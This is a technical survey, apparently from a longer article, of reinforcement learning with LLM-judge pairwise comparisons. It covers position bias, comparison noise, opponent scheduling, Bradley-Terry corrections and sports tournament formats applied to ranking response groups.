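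The unanimity rule also changes the target. The chance of two wins against a random opponent equals W² plus the response's opponent luck, so the rule favours responses whose results vary more between opponents. For example, suppose two responses each have a win rate of 0.5. If one has an even chance against every opponent, it wins unanimously 25% of the time. If the other always beats half the field and always loses to the rest, it wins unanimously 50% of the time.

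Writing-Zero leaves open whether a split vote should score 0 instead. Arithmetically, 0 is the better choice, because the expected advantage becomes p² – (1 – p)² = 2p – 1, which is the win probability on a scale from –1 to 1 and averages zero over random pairs. In practice, the difference may be small. The main model used a single vote, and the version with two votes scored 8.35 against 8.29 on a writing benchmark and 3.86 against 3.84 on the paper's own test set.

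### Position bias

Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Writing-Zero tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on pairs shown in both orders and found that it scored the first response higher around 60% of the time. The paper's own judge initially favoured the second response, but after further training on pairs in both orders, it preferred the first about half the time.

Suppose the judge prefers i with probability p + b when i comes first and p – b when it comes second. If the trainer always shows i first, its win probability is too high by b. Subtracting the group mean removes this only if b is the same for every response. If the order is random, the average is p again, and the bias becomes part of the judge noise:

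p(1 – p) = average variance within an order + b²

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons alone, Yu (2026) proves the corresponding result for the gradient. If a judge sometimes picks whichever response comes first, and the order does not depend on the responses, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks, because those verdicts carry no information about the responses, and its variance grows. Yu's experiments support this: training collapsed when 25% of verdicts were wrong at random, but the same share of wrong verdicts barely affected it when they came from position bias or fell on near-ties.

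Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the position bias from every pair, but requires a second verdict. The average has variance ½ · (p(1 – p) – b²), compared with ½ · p(1 – p) for the average of two verdicts in independently random orders. For an evenly matched pair and b = 0.1, which corresponds to picking the first response 60% of the time, the variances are 0.120 and 0.125.

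The trainer could instead use the second verdict on a second opponent. Judging both orders is better only if b² is larger than the opponent luck. For A in the ordered table with b = 0.1, judging both orders gives a variance of 0.103, against 0.105 for a second opponent. In the cyclic table, judging both orders is much worse, at 0.200 against 0.125. ArenaRL (Zhang et al.) judges both orders, adds up each response's two scores and awards the match to the higher total, so a fixed bonus for coming first cancels exactly.

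A presentation flip, where the judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses is swapped, is weak evidence of position bias. A judge with no bias and no preference between the two responses flips half the time. With b = 0.1, it picks the first response 60% of the time but still flips only 52% of the time. The direction of the flips shows the bias more clearly, because this judge picks the first response in both orders 36% of the time and the second in both orders 16% of the time.

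### Whether comparisons are less noisy than scores

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found in experiments with paid online workers that comparisons were less noisy per judgement than scores on a variety of tasks, and usually faster to collect. But a comparison typically carries less information than a score, so it gives the better estimate only if its noise is low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that comparisons avoid calibration problems, such as an evaluator who gives inflated marks or whose standards drift.

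Zhang and colleagues describe in *ArenaRL* how the ratio of signal to noise in a language-model judge's scores falls as responses grow more alike. The scores then mostly reflect the judge's errors, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They found that scoring models for image generation gave similar images nearly identical scores. Win rates from all pairs spread out between 0 and 1, which Wang and colleagues argue makes the advantages more reliable.

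Comparisons help only if they raise the ratio of real differences to noise. A wider spread is not enough, because win rates in a group of eight would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 even if the judge decided every match by tossing a coin. Dividing by the standard deviation also evens out the spread. Wang and colleagues' image model scored 69.5 on their benchmark after training on win rates, against 63.6 after training on scores from the best scoring model and 61.3 before training. However, the judge that compared images was a reasoning version of that scoring model, so the gain may come partly from a better judge.

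Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, turn the argument into a testable condition. If each score equals true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ_score, the difference between two scores has noise of √2 · σ_score. If a comparison depends on the true difference plus noise σ_comp, it ranks the pair more reliably when

σ_comp < √2 · σ_score

This sets one comparison against two scores, but in a group every score serves in many comparisons. Eight scores rank eight responses, while all-play-all takes 28 matches. A fairer test gives both methods the same number of judge calls and spreads the matches evenly over all pairs. For closely matched responses, a win-or-loss verdict keeps only 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the noisy difference behind it. The condition for a group of G then becomes

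σ_comp < √( 4G / (π(G – 1)) ) · σ_score

The factor on the right is 1.21 for a group of eight and approaches 1.13 as the group grows. Comparisons can therefore be slightly noisier than scores and still do better for the same amount of judging, but the allowance for extra noise is smaller than the original condition suggests. Each comparison also requires the judge to read two texts.

Zhao and colleagues measured both kinds of noise on 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. The judge was Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. In units of the experts' scale, they report noise of 35.65 for ranking by scores and 7.85 for comparisons, and conclude that comparisons are 4.5 times less noisy.

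The measurements show a weak judge that compares responses somewhat better than it scores them, but the ratio exaggerates the difference. The judge's scores had almost no relation to the experts' grades, with an R-squared of 0.003, and the 35.65 comes from dividing by a slope of 0.028 that is barely distinguishable from zero. For responses one grade apart, noise of 7.85 means that the judge picks the better one 55% of the time, and noise of 35.65 would mean 51%. The comparisons also do not fit the model behind the condition, in which noise is fixed and larger gaps should be easier to judge. Accuracy was 64% at a gap of three grades but 56% at four, where the estimated noise rose to 25.5. Only 53 pairs were four grades apart, so the drop may be due to chance.

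Their training runs do not show a clear benefit from comparison either. After 500 steps, the policy trained on scores won 49.0% of matches on the AlpacaEval benchmark, while three policies trained by comparison with a single fixed opponent won 46.5%, 48.2% and 51.2%. After a correction for length, the policy trained on scores had the highest win rate, at 37.4%, compared with 34.3% to 35.8% for the other three. The scores in these runs came from a dedicated reward model instead of Qwen3-14B, which may explain why they worked so much better than expected from the noise measurements.

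Other evidence also suggests that whether comparisons are less noisy than separate scores depends on the judge. Yu found comparisons by language models to be 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than separate scores, with a larger gap for the stronger judge. In Writing-Zero, however, a scoring model agreed with human preferences on 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the comparing judge. The scoring model had trained on all of the project's roughly 200,000 preference pairs, and the comparing judge on far fewer. It is therefore plausible that comparisons are less noisy for a general-purpose model without special training as a judge, but this does not hold for all judges.

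### What averages out over a batch

Noise in single matches may not matter much, because no update relies on one match. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) states that, when training on a single problem, averaging over n responses divides the variance of the update by n and leaves its expected direction unchanged. A step with 128 prompts and eight responses to each contains 1,024 rewards. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.46, their average has a standard deviation of 0.014, far below the gap of 0.13 between A and B.

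Averaging over many matches reduces the noise, but only for patterns that the prompts have in common. If stories with concrete detail tend to win, a thousand results will show this even though each is unreliable. Those results still won't establish which of eight particular stories is best, because each story has only a few matches of its own.

Noise also slows training. Zhou and colleagues bound how far a policy remains from the best one after n steps, under standard smoothness conditions. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/n, the bound is proportional to the variance of the gradient divided by n, so twice the variance can require twice as many steps. If the learning rate stays constant, part of the gap remains however long training lasts.

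In a full round robin, every pair in a group of G responses is matched. With win rates as rewards, the gradient is then a U-statistic, the average over all pairs of half the update that trains both participants in a match. The judge's random errors are independent from match to match, so the variance they add is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, G(G – 1)/2, rather than to G. Going from four responses to eight raises the number of matches from 6 to 28 and cuts this part of the variance by a factor of almost five.

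None of this helps with errors that always go in the same direction. Yu trained policies for a landing task with a language model as judge, and in all five runs they learned a requirement stated in plain language. But they landed far less often than policies trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training, nearly all attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge's choices between them were close to chance.

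### How many matches to buy

Under a fixed budget, more matches per response mean fewer responses. Let c be the cost of generating a response and k the cost of a match. Let S be the variance that one response's update would have if its win rate were known exactly, and N the variance that a single match adds. With m matches against separate random opponents, a budget T pays for T/(c + mk) responses, and the average update has variance

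(S + N/m) · (c + mk) / T

Multiplying out gives one term that grows with m, S · k · m, and one that shrinks, N · c / m. They balance at

m* = √( (N/S) · (c/k) )

More matches are worthwhile when matches are noisy, responses don't differ clearly, and the judge takes little compute. If gradients are about equally long for all responses, N/S is roughly the average noise of a match divided by the variance of the true win rates. For a policy that writes A to D equally often, this ratio is 0.2375/0.0125 = 19.

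| Cost of a match | best number of matches per response |
|---|---|
| a tenth of a response | 14 |
| the same as a response | 4.4 |
| four times a response | 2.2 |

If each verdict counts for both participants, each result takes half as much judging, and the best number of matches per response rises by a factor of √2. The middle row becomes 6.2, close to the seven matches that each response plays in a round robin of eight. The best number also rises as the policy's responses become more similar. If all the gaps in the table were ten times smaller, the best number would be ten times larger.

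Differences between prompts pull the other way. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refine Zhou and colleagues' result and give the exact mean squared error of the gradient for B prompts with G responses each:

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G – 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and the other two measure variation among responses to the same prompt. More prompts can reduce c₁, but better judging cannot. Including c₁ in the formula for m* is equivalent to adding G · c₁ to S, so the best number of matches falls when prompts vary a great deal.

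For a fixed total of BG responses, the same expression gives a best group size of 1 + √(c₃/c₁). A noisier reward increases c₃, which favours larger groups. If the judge compares each response with one separate opponent from outside the group, the reward variance in the ordered example is 0.25 instead of 0.0125, which could make √(c₃/c₁) up to 4.5 times larger.

Experiments support the general pattern but do not establish exact numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with 1,024 responses per step and tried group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 did best at nearly every checkpoint, although most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. They used checkable answers, so the best size may differ when rewards come from matches. Yu tested ways to use fewer comparisons in tasks with many steps. A tenth of the usual number was enough when the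 judge compared all pairs at a few points in time, but not when it compared one random pair at every step.

### When dividing by the standard deviation creates bias

All these results assume that noise enters the update in proportion to its size. Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this assumption, because the same noisy results determine both the reward and the divisor. Zhou and colleagues show that, with this division, standard GRPO is not exactly a U-statistic but approaches one as the group grows.

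Suppose each group contains the same two responses, and the judge compares each response with ten outside opponents. A steady response always wins six matches, while an erratic one wins seven in four groups out of five and none in the fifth, perhaps because the judge occasionally mistakes it for a refusal. The steady response has the higher average win rate, 0.60 against 0.56, so plain advantages slightly favour it. But standardised advantages in a group of two are always +1 and –1, whatever the size of the gap. The erratic response gets +1 four times out of five and averages +0.6, so training makes it more likely. More data would not help, because the expected update itself favours the worse response.

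Yu observed the same effect in a simple test with two options. The first always gave a reward of 0, and the second gave 1 nine times in ten and –20 otherwise, for an average of –1.1. GRPO with standardised rewards settled on the second option, despite its lower average, in all 20 runs. With plain advantages, it settled on the first.

This reversal cannot happen when each response has a single, independent win-or-loss result. Exchanging the results of two responses leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the one with the higher win rate still has the higher expected advantage. In that case, dividing by each group's standard deviation distorts the relative weights of prompts. A round robin has a similar problem. If a judge ranks eight responses perfectly, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33, and if it decides each match by coin toss, about 0.19. After division, both groups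 have the same influence on the policy, although the coin-toss results contain no information. Yu's own algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which rescales all groups equally and preserves their relative weights.

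## How the choice of opponent distorts the reward

More matches make a win rate less noisy, but they do not correct the bias that arises when some responses meet easier opponents than others. In sport, the difficulty of a team's opponents is called its *strength of schedule*. A team that wins eight games out of ten may be worse than one that wins six out of ten against stronger opponents. Until 2018, men's college basketball in the United States used a correction called the ratings percentage index to help select teams for its national tournament. A team's own winning percentage made up only a quarter of the index, and the records of its opponents and of their opponents made up the rest.

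The ordered table can produce the same problem. Suppose B is scored only against D, and A only against B. B beats D with probability 0.7 and A beats B with probability 0.6, so B has the higher expected reward even though A is the better response. With more matches on the same schedule, the measured rewards would be more likely to rank B above A.

Adding the opponent's strength to each result corrects the order. In the Bradley-Terry fit, B has a strength of 0.21 and D has a strength of −0.65. A's win probability of 0.6 against B means a lead of 0.41, so A performed like a response of strength 0.62. B's win probability of 0.7 against D means a lead of 0.85, so B performed like a response of strength 0.20. Chess players call this figure a performance rating.

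If trainers draw opponents at random from the policy, some responses face stronger opponents than others by chance, but these differences average out over many groups. The rewards become biased when the rule for choosing opponents treats responses differently. Trainers can avoid this bias by giving every response in a group the same opponents, or they can let the opponents differ and correct the results afterwards.

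### Giving every response the same opponents

*Tournament Style RL* fixes the opponents before training starts. It uses a small set of reference answers, ranked from poor to good. During training, each response is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of them that it beats. With five references, a group of eight responses would need 40 judge calls. The rewards need no correction because every response faces the same opponents, and rewards from different stages of training are comparable because the references never change. On four subjective tasks and with two models, the method did clearly better than existing approaches, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

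A schedule with a single shared opponent takes less compute, because each response needs only one comparison. In the baseline that *RRC* tries to improve on, the opponent is the policy's own greedy answer, written by picking the most probable token at every step. The reward is the judge's probability of preferring the response to that answer. *RRC* proposes two alternatives. One matches all the responses in a group with each other and counts each response's wins. The other samples eight answers per prompt from a fixed reference policy in advance and counts how many of these *anchors* each response beats.

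With 8-billion-parameter models as policy and judge, the greedy baseline won 35.8% of matches on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, all-play-all won 38.7% and anchors won 39.4%. With a smaller judge, however, anchors scored 35.8%, below all-play-all at 36.4%.

For a group of eight responses, anchors take 64 comparisons and all-play-all takes 28, although *RRC* presents anchors as the more efficient method. With a group of this size, anchors save comparisons only when there are three or fewer. Training with anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, perhaps because the judge can compare a response with a stored anchor as soon as the response is finished. Generating the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

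Having the judge compare against the greedy answer more often did not close the gap. With the smaller judge and as many judge calls as the other methods, the baseline reached only 32.8%. This would be expected if opponent luck matters, since repeated verdicts on one opponent do not reduce it. The baseline also turns verdicts into rewards differently, so the opponent may not explain the whole gap. Adding anchors helped up to a point, but results levelled off and dipped slightly at 256 anchors, possibly because many were near-copies.

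*RRC* also argues that anchors should not come from the current policy, because they would improve along with it. The reward for the same response would then fall over time, so the policy would be optimizing a changing objective. This argument has two weaknesses. Its proof includes a gradient term for the anchors, but ordinary training code treats opponents as fixed during a step, so this term never enters the update. Also, any fall in reward that is the same for the whole group disappears when the trainer subtracts the group mean.

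Aggarwal and colleagues take the shared opponent from the group itself, as Writing-Zero does. They pick one response at random as the *pivot*. The judge compares it with each of the others in both orders and scores both texts from 0 to 10. For eight responses, this takes 14 judge calls, while comparing all pairs in both orders would take 56. The pivot's reward is its average score against all the others, and each other response's reward is its average score against the pivot.

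The pivot therefore faces different opponents from the rest of the group. Suppose a version counts wins, and the group has one A, one B and three copies of D. If B is the pivot, A meets only B and has an expected reward of 0.6. B meets everyone and has an expected reward of (0.4 + 3 · 0.7)/4 = 0.625, so it again overtakes A by beating weak opponents. Giving the pivot a reward of 0.5, the expected result of a match against itself, would put it on the same scale as the others. This problem may be smaller with scores from 0 to 10, if the judge scores each text on its own merits.

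Aggarwal and colleagues tested the options by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with itself as the judge:

| What the judge compares | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| nothing (separate scores) | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| each response with one pivot | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| all pairs | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

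The pivot schedule did worse than the all-pairs schedule on every measure, and on hard prompts it was no better than no training. But it used only a quarter as many judge calls, so extra noise may explain the difference just as well as the choice of schedule.

### Even matches reveal the most

A shared opponent gives everyone the same schedule, but it can still be a poor choice if it is much stronger or weaker than the group. In the Bradley-Terry model, the derivative of a result's log-likelihood with respect to a response's strength is X – p, where X is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of this derivative is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one match reveals about strength:

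information = p(1 – p)

The information from a match is highest when the match is even, at 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a win probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99. It therefore takes about three matches at 0.9, or 25 at 0.99, to learn as much as from one even match.

A match gives the most information about strength when the two sides are evenly matched. Results are less noisy when one side is the clear favourite, but win rates are also less sensitive to strength there. If p is the win probability, a small gain in strength raises p by p(1 – p) times the gain, and the variance of the result is also p(1 – p). The information is the square of the sensitivity divided by the variance, which equals p(1 – p) and is largest at p = 1/2.

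An opponent that is far too strong leaves almost no signal. If eight responses each have a 1% chance of beating it, all eight lose in 92% of groups, and every advantage is zero. In nearly all the other groups, exactly one response wins. Standard GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, for what may have been a fluke. If the opponent is far too weak, all eight responses usually win, and a single losing response gets an advantage of −2.65.

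*Writing-RL* (2025), a method for training models on long-form writing, had both problems with fixed references. When the references were the model's own answers, the model soon won nearly every match and stopped improving. When they were the best answers available, the model won so rarely early on that training became unstable.

This is a good reason to use references of graded quality. Suppose a panel has four references, with strengths of –3, –1, 1 and 3. Together they give 0.48 units of information about a response of strength 0, and 0.38 about one of strength 3. Four references of strength 0 would give 1.00 and 0.18. The graded panel is less informative about responses of middling strength but stays informative over a wider range, though it gives only 0.05 units about a response of strength 6.

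Choosing opponents carefully gains much less when they come from the same group. For A in the ordered table, a match with B gives 0.24 units of information, compared with an average of 0.20 for a match with a random opponent.

### Elo-Evolve's pool of outside models

Zhao and colleagues used ratings to keep matches close. Elo-Evolve trains a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, against three other models, with ratings that Zhao and colleagues assigned by size and estimated ability: 1400 for Qwen2.5-14B, 1700 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2000 for Qwen3-8B. The policy starts at 1350, and its rating changes with its results. For each prompt, the trainer picks an opponent with probability proportional to

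exp(–|policy's rating – opponent's rating| / T)

The *temperature* T controls how strongly the rule favours close matches. At T = 200, the policy initially faces Qwen2.5-14B on 79% of prompts and Qwen3-8B on 4%, but Qwen3-8B's share grows to 78% as the policy's rating rises. At T = 20, the policy almost always faces the opponent closest in rating, while at T = 2000 all three opponents remain about equally likely.

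The method needs little compute because it generates the opponents' answers to all training prompts in advance and uses only one judge call per response. All responses to a prompt are compared with the same stored answer, so none in the group faces an easier opponent than the others.

The table compares training against the pool with training against a single opponent. It shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with length-corrected rates in brackets. The untrained model scored 33.4 (33.6).

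| Opponent in training | after 300 steps | after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.8 (37.5) | 37.6 (35.7) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8 (35.0) | 48.2 (35.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.2 (34.5) | 51.2 (35.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 (32.6) | 46.5 (34.3) |
| Elo-Evolve's pool | 48.1 (35.0) | 51.2 (38.0) |

The raw win rates fit the theory. Training against the smallest opponent, which the policy presumably beat most of the time, raised the win rate least, and training against the highest-rated opponent raised it less than training against either of the two in between. This pattern does not hold once the scores are corrected for answer length. The policy trained against the smallest model had the best corrected score after 300 steps and was level with the other single-opponent policies after 500. Much of the apparent benefit of stronger opponents may therefore come from longer answers. Elo-Evolve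 had the best corrected score after 500 steps, but its lead of about two points is weak evidence because its score had varied by three points between checkpoints.

Elo-Evolve also got worse later in training at T = 20, where its win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a decline in its main opponent, Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B was not being trained, and its answers were stored in advance, so they could not have changed. The figures they cite for its decline, 8.15 and then 7.86 on the MT-Bench benchmark, are the scores of a policy trained against Qwen3-8B. More likely, long training against one opponent and one judge made the policy worse by other standards. The run at T = 200, which changed opponents gradually, avoided this drop.

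### Why matched opponents hide progress

If a policy always meets opponents of its own strength, it wins about half its matches, however strong it is. A policy rated 1400 facing opponents rated 1400 has the same expected win rate as one rated 2000 facing opponents rated 2000, although the second would beat the first 97% of the time. The rewards in Yang and colleagues' work have the same limitation. They use these rewards only to check that the reward computation is working, and they test the models on other tasks to judge progress and choose tournament settings.

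A rating can show progress when a win rate cannot, but only relative to the judge and the opponent pool. In Elo-Evolve, the run at T = 20 finished with a rating of 2400, the highest of the three temperatures, even though its benchmark score had collapsed. Fixed references have the advantage that the raw win rate against them can rise as the policy improves, at least until the policy beats them all.

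### Reasoning Arena's correction

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets solutions face different opponents and corrects for the differences afterwards. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers, using groups of eight solutions. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, checking the answers gives every solution the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. Reasoning Arena sends these groups, a little under half of them all, to a judge that sees the correct answer and compares the solutions' reasoning.

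The solutions finish at different times, and the judge compares each new one with the best, median and worst of those already finished, ranked by their raw win rates so far. The second solution has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group needs at most 1 + 2 + 5 · 3 = 18 judge calls.

| Method | Opponents | Judge calls for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Tournament Style RL* | fixed answers of graded quality | 8 per reference |
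| *RRC*'s baseline | the policy's greedy answer | 8 |
| *RRC* with anchors | eight stored answers | 64 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues' pivot | one response from the group | 14 |
| Elo-Evolve | an outside model with a similar rating | 8 |
| Reasoning Arena | current best, median and worst | at most 18 |

The best and worst solutions are included to bracket the newcomer's strength, but they are not the most informative opponents. If the best is two units of strength above the newcomer, the worst is two units below, and the median is level with it, the three matches give 0.46 units of information. Three matches against opponents of equal strength to the newcomer would give 0.75.

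A newcomer's raw win rate depends on which three opponents it met, so Zhou and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results in the group. They first turn each verdict into an outcome o(i,j), which is γ for a win, ½ for a tie and 1 – γ for a loss, where ½ < γ ≤ 1. Setting γ below 1 treats a win as less than certain evidence, which pulls the estimated strengths together. At γ = 0.9, for example, a true win probability of 0.8 becomes an average outcome of 0.74.

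They then add a mirror image of every match, so that a result of o(i,j) for i also appears as 1 – o(i,j) for j. Finally, they find the strengths s that minimise

– Σ [ o(i,j) · log p(i,j) + (1 – o(i,j)) · log p(j,i) ] + ½ · Σ s(i)²

Here p(i,j) is the win probability that the strengths imply. The first sum measures how badly the strengths fit the results. The second is an *L2 penalty*, which pulls every strength towards zero and prevents extreme estimates when there are few matches.

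The mirroring cannot remove position bias, although Zhou and colleagues present it as part of their defence against it. Swapping i and j in the first sum and replacing o with 1 – o gives the same expression. Mirroring therefore counts every match twice, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. The trainer also shows each pair in random order, which does help because it turns position bias into noise.

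The fit solves the problem at the start of this section. With many matches between A and B and between B and D, it rates A 0.41 above B and B 0.85 above D. It predicts that A would beat D 78% of the time, although the two never met, and the true figure is 80%.

The model averaged 46.3 on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks when trained on checked answers alone. Adding a full round robin with raw win rates for the uninformative groups raised the average to 53.5, while a schedule with fewer matches and the Bradley-Terry fit raised it to 53.9. Scoring responses separately in these groups gave 51.3. The two tournament versions performed about equally well. The one with fewer matches did worse on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest, but better on the 2026 paper, and each paper has only 30 problems. Because the two versions differ in both schedule and reward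 formula, the experiment does not show how much the Bradley-Terry correction contributes.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that each response has a single strength. Suppose that, for the responses in the cyclic table, the judge compares A with B and B with C many times, but never A with C. The fit multiplies the odds along the chain and gives A odds of 81 to 1 over C, although C actually beats A nine times in ten. With a full round robin, which includes that match, the fit would rate all three equal. In Reasoning Arena, at least 10 of a group's 28 pairs never meet, so their results are inferred from the other matches.

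Its judge also weighs more than one quality, which makes a single strength score for each solution less plausible. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, where the correct answer was 27, the judge preferred a solution that reached 20 from a false pattern to one that guessed 41, because the first showed some reasoning and its answer was closer. Solutions that are better on one of these qualities and worse on the other may not fit on a single scale.

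The matches must also connect the whole group. Suppose A plays only B, and C plays only D. A and C each win 60% of their matches, but no result links the two pairs. The L2 penalty centres each pair's scores on zero, so A and C both get about +0.20, and B and D about –0.20. This ranks C above B, even though B would beat C 60% of the time if they played. Zhou and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the scores well defined even when the matches are disconnected, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong. Their schedule avoids the problem because every new solution plays at least one earlier one.

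Even connected matches may be too few to determine a response's strength. If a response wins all its matches and γ is 1, the results alone set no upper limit on its estimated strength, because a higher value always fits better. A late solution that is evenly matched with its three opponents wins all three matches one time in eight. The penalty then determines how far its estimated strength exceeds theirs. Against opponents of strength zero, three wins out of three give an estimate of 1.29, and seven out of seven give 1.87. Giving the lower estimate after fewer matches is reasonable caution, but a solution that finishes late, and so plays only three matches, has less chance of earning the top reward.

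Reasoning Arena also chooses opponents from earlier results, ranking them by the same raw win rates that it later corrects. This does not invalidate the fit, because given the earlier results, the choice of the next opponent provides no further information about any solution's strength. The likelihood is therefore the same as if the schedule had been fixed in advance. However, one lucky verdict can make a mediocre solution the "best" opponent for the next new solution.

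The order in which solutions finish is a bigger concern. Short solutions tend to finish first, so they are matched against each other early and then serve as opponents for longer ones. This is harmless if the Bradley-Terry model holds. But if the judge behaves differently when two solutions differ in length, that effect may appear in the fit as a difference in strength.

The last step is *min-max scaling*, which maps the lowest fitted strength to 0 and the highest to 1, however small the difference between them. Suppose eight equally good solutions play a full round robin, and the judge calls 27 ties and one win. With γ = 1, the fit gives the winner a strength of about +0.2, the loser −0.2 and the other six 0. Min-max scaling turns these into rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, whereas the raw win rates would have been 0.57, 0.43 and 0.50.

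In Reasoning Arena, min-max scaling makes almost no difference, because the training algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes the scaling. With or without it, a single verdict gives the winner +2 and the loser –2. An algorithm that only subtracts the group mean would give them +0.5 and –0.5 with the scaling, and +0.07 and –0.07 with raw win rates.

ArenaRL has the same problem because it replaces results with ranks. The best of eight responses gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0 and the rest are evenly spaced between them, so after standardisation the advantages always range from –1.53 to +1.53. Even random verdicts produce large advantages after standardisation, though Zhou and colleagues cite the large average size of Reasoning Arena's advantages as a sign that tournaments give a stronger training signal.

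## Tournament formats as ways of ranking a group

ArenaRL ranks the responses in a group by holding a tournament among them, and its developers tried several formats. Sports organisers have long faced a similar problem, because they too must rank a field with a limited number of matches. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) reviews the research on their solutions and uses the term *efficacy* for a tournament's ability to reveal the true ranking of its players.

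### The formats

In a *round robin*, every response plays every other response once. This is the all-play-all schedule from the earlier sections, and it ranks responses by win rate.

In a *knockout*, or single-elimination, tournament, responses meet in pairs, the losers drop out, and the winners play on until one is left. Each match removes one response, so N responses need N – 1 matches. The organiser can draw the pairs at random or *seed* them, using estimates of strength to keep the favourites apart. With eight responses, standard seeding opens with seed 1 against 8, 4 against 5, 2 against 7 and 3 against 6. If the favourites keep winning, 1 then meets 4, 2 meets 3, and the top two seeds meet in the final.

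*Double elimination* removes a response only after its second loss. Losers in the main bracket move to a second bracket, and the winners of the two brackets play the final. If the unbeaten finalist loses, the two play again. Every response except the champion loses twice and the champion loses at most once, so a tournament of N responses takes 2N – 2 or 2N – 1 matches.

The *Swiss system* dates from a chess tournament in Zürich in 1895. Each round pairs responses that have about the same number of wins so far, and no response is eliminated. The tournament ends after a fixed number of rounds. Several responses usually finish level, so the format needs a tie-break. A simple one is the *Buchholz score*, the total number of wins by a response's opponents. Ranking tied responses by this score, highest first, corrects for differences in the strength of their opponents.

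| Format | Matches for N responses | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | N(N – 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Knockout | N – 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Double elimination | 2N – 2 or 2N – 1 | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 |
| Swiss with log₂ N rounds | (N/2) · log₂ N | 12 | 32 |

### How often the best response wins

The four responses in the ordered table are few enough to work out by hand. Suppose a knockout opens with A against D and B against C. A beats D with probability 0.8, then meets B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, so A wins the tournament with probability

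0.8 · (0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.7) = 0.512

The figure is 0.462 if A opens against C instead, and 0.444 if A opens against B. A random draw makes the three pairings equally likely, so the average is 0.473. Perfect seeding therefore gives A about four percentage points more than a random draw does.

| Format | Matches | A finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, random draw | 3 | 47.3% |
| Knockout, A seeded against D | 3 | 51.2% |
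| Swiss, two rounds | 4 | 47.3% |
| Round robin, ties broken by lot | 6 | 47.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 6 or 7 | 55.3% |

With four responses, the Swiss tournament picks its winner in the same way as the random knockout, because the two first-round winners meet in the second round, just as they would in a final. With N responses and log₂ N rounds, only one response wins all its matches, and like a knockout champion, it beats another unbeaten response in every round. The extra matches affect only the lower places.

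The round robin takes twice as many matches as the knockout but is no better at picking A. Each response plays only three matches, so ties for first place are common. A finishes first or joint first 65% of the time, but ties are broken at random, so A is picked much less often than that. Double elimination takes about as many matches as the round robin and uses more of them on the responses that can still win.

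Round robins do better in larger fields, where each player has more matches. *A simulation comparison of tournament designs for the World Men's Handball Championships* (2018) found that, with 24 teams, a round robin gave the strongest teams the best chance of winning, though it would take 276 matches.

Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, asked how best to use a limited number of matches. They simulated each format a million times with 32 players, under six sets of win probabilities. One set uses the rule behind the ordered table, in which each step in rank adds 0.1 to the win probability. The Swiss system was the most accurate format for its number of matches, especially at ranking the whole field. Playing three matches instead of one in each knockout pairing was wasteful, and the extra matches were more useful in a second knockout with a different draw.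 This agrees with the earlier result that a comparison with a new opponent is never worse than another comparison with the same one. Seeding helped substantially only when the organiser knew the true ranking better than is realistic.

Sziklai and colleagues also summarise older studies. David derived exact winning probabilities for small fields in 1959, but a round robin of eight has 268 million possible outcomes, so later researchers mostly used simulation. Marchand found in 2002 that seeded and random knockouts may differ less than people expect. In 2009 Scarf and colleagues simulated formats with data from Champions League football and proposed many measures of success besides who wins. Ryvkin and Ortmann showed in 2008 that adding players to a knockout or round robin does not always make the best one less likely to win. If abilities have a fat-tailed distribution, the best player's chance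 can rise as well as fall, presumably because the best player in a larger field is then often further ahead of the rest. Responses sampled from one policy tend to be similar, so this effect is unlikely to help much in training.

### A champion or a reward for every response

Sports use knockout tournaments mainly to find a champion. But in training, the update multiplies each response's gradient by that response's advantage, so the sixth-best response needs a useful score as much as the best one does.

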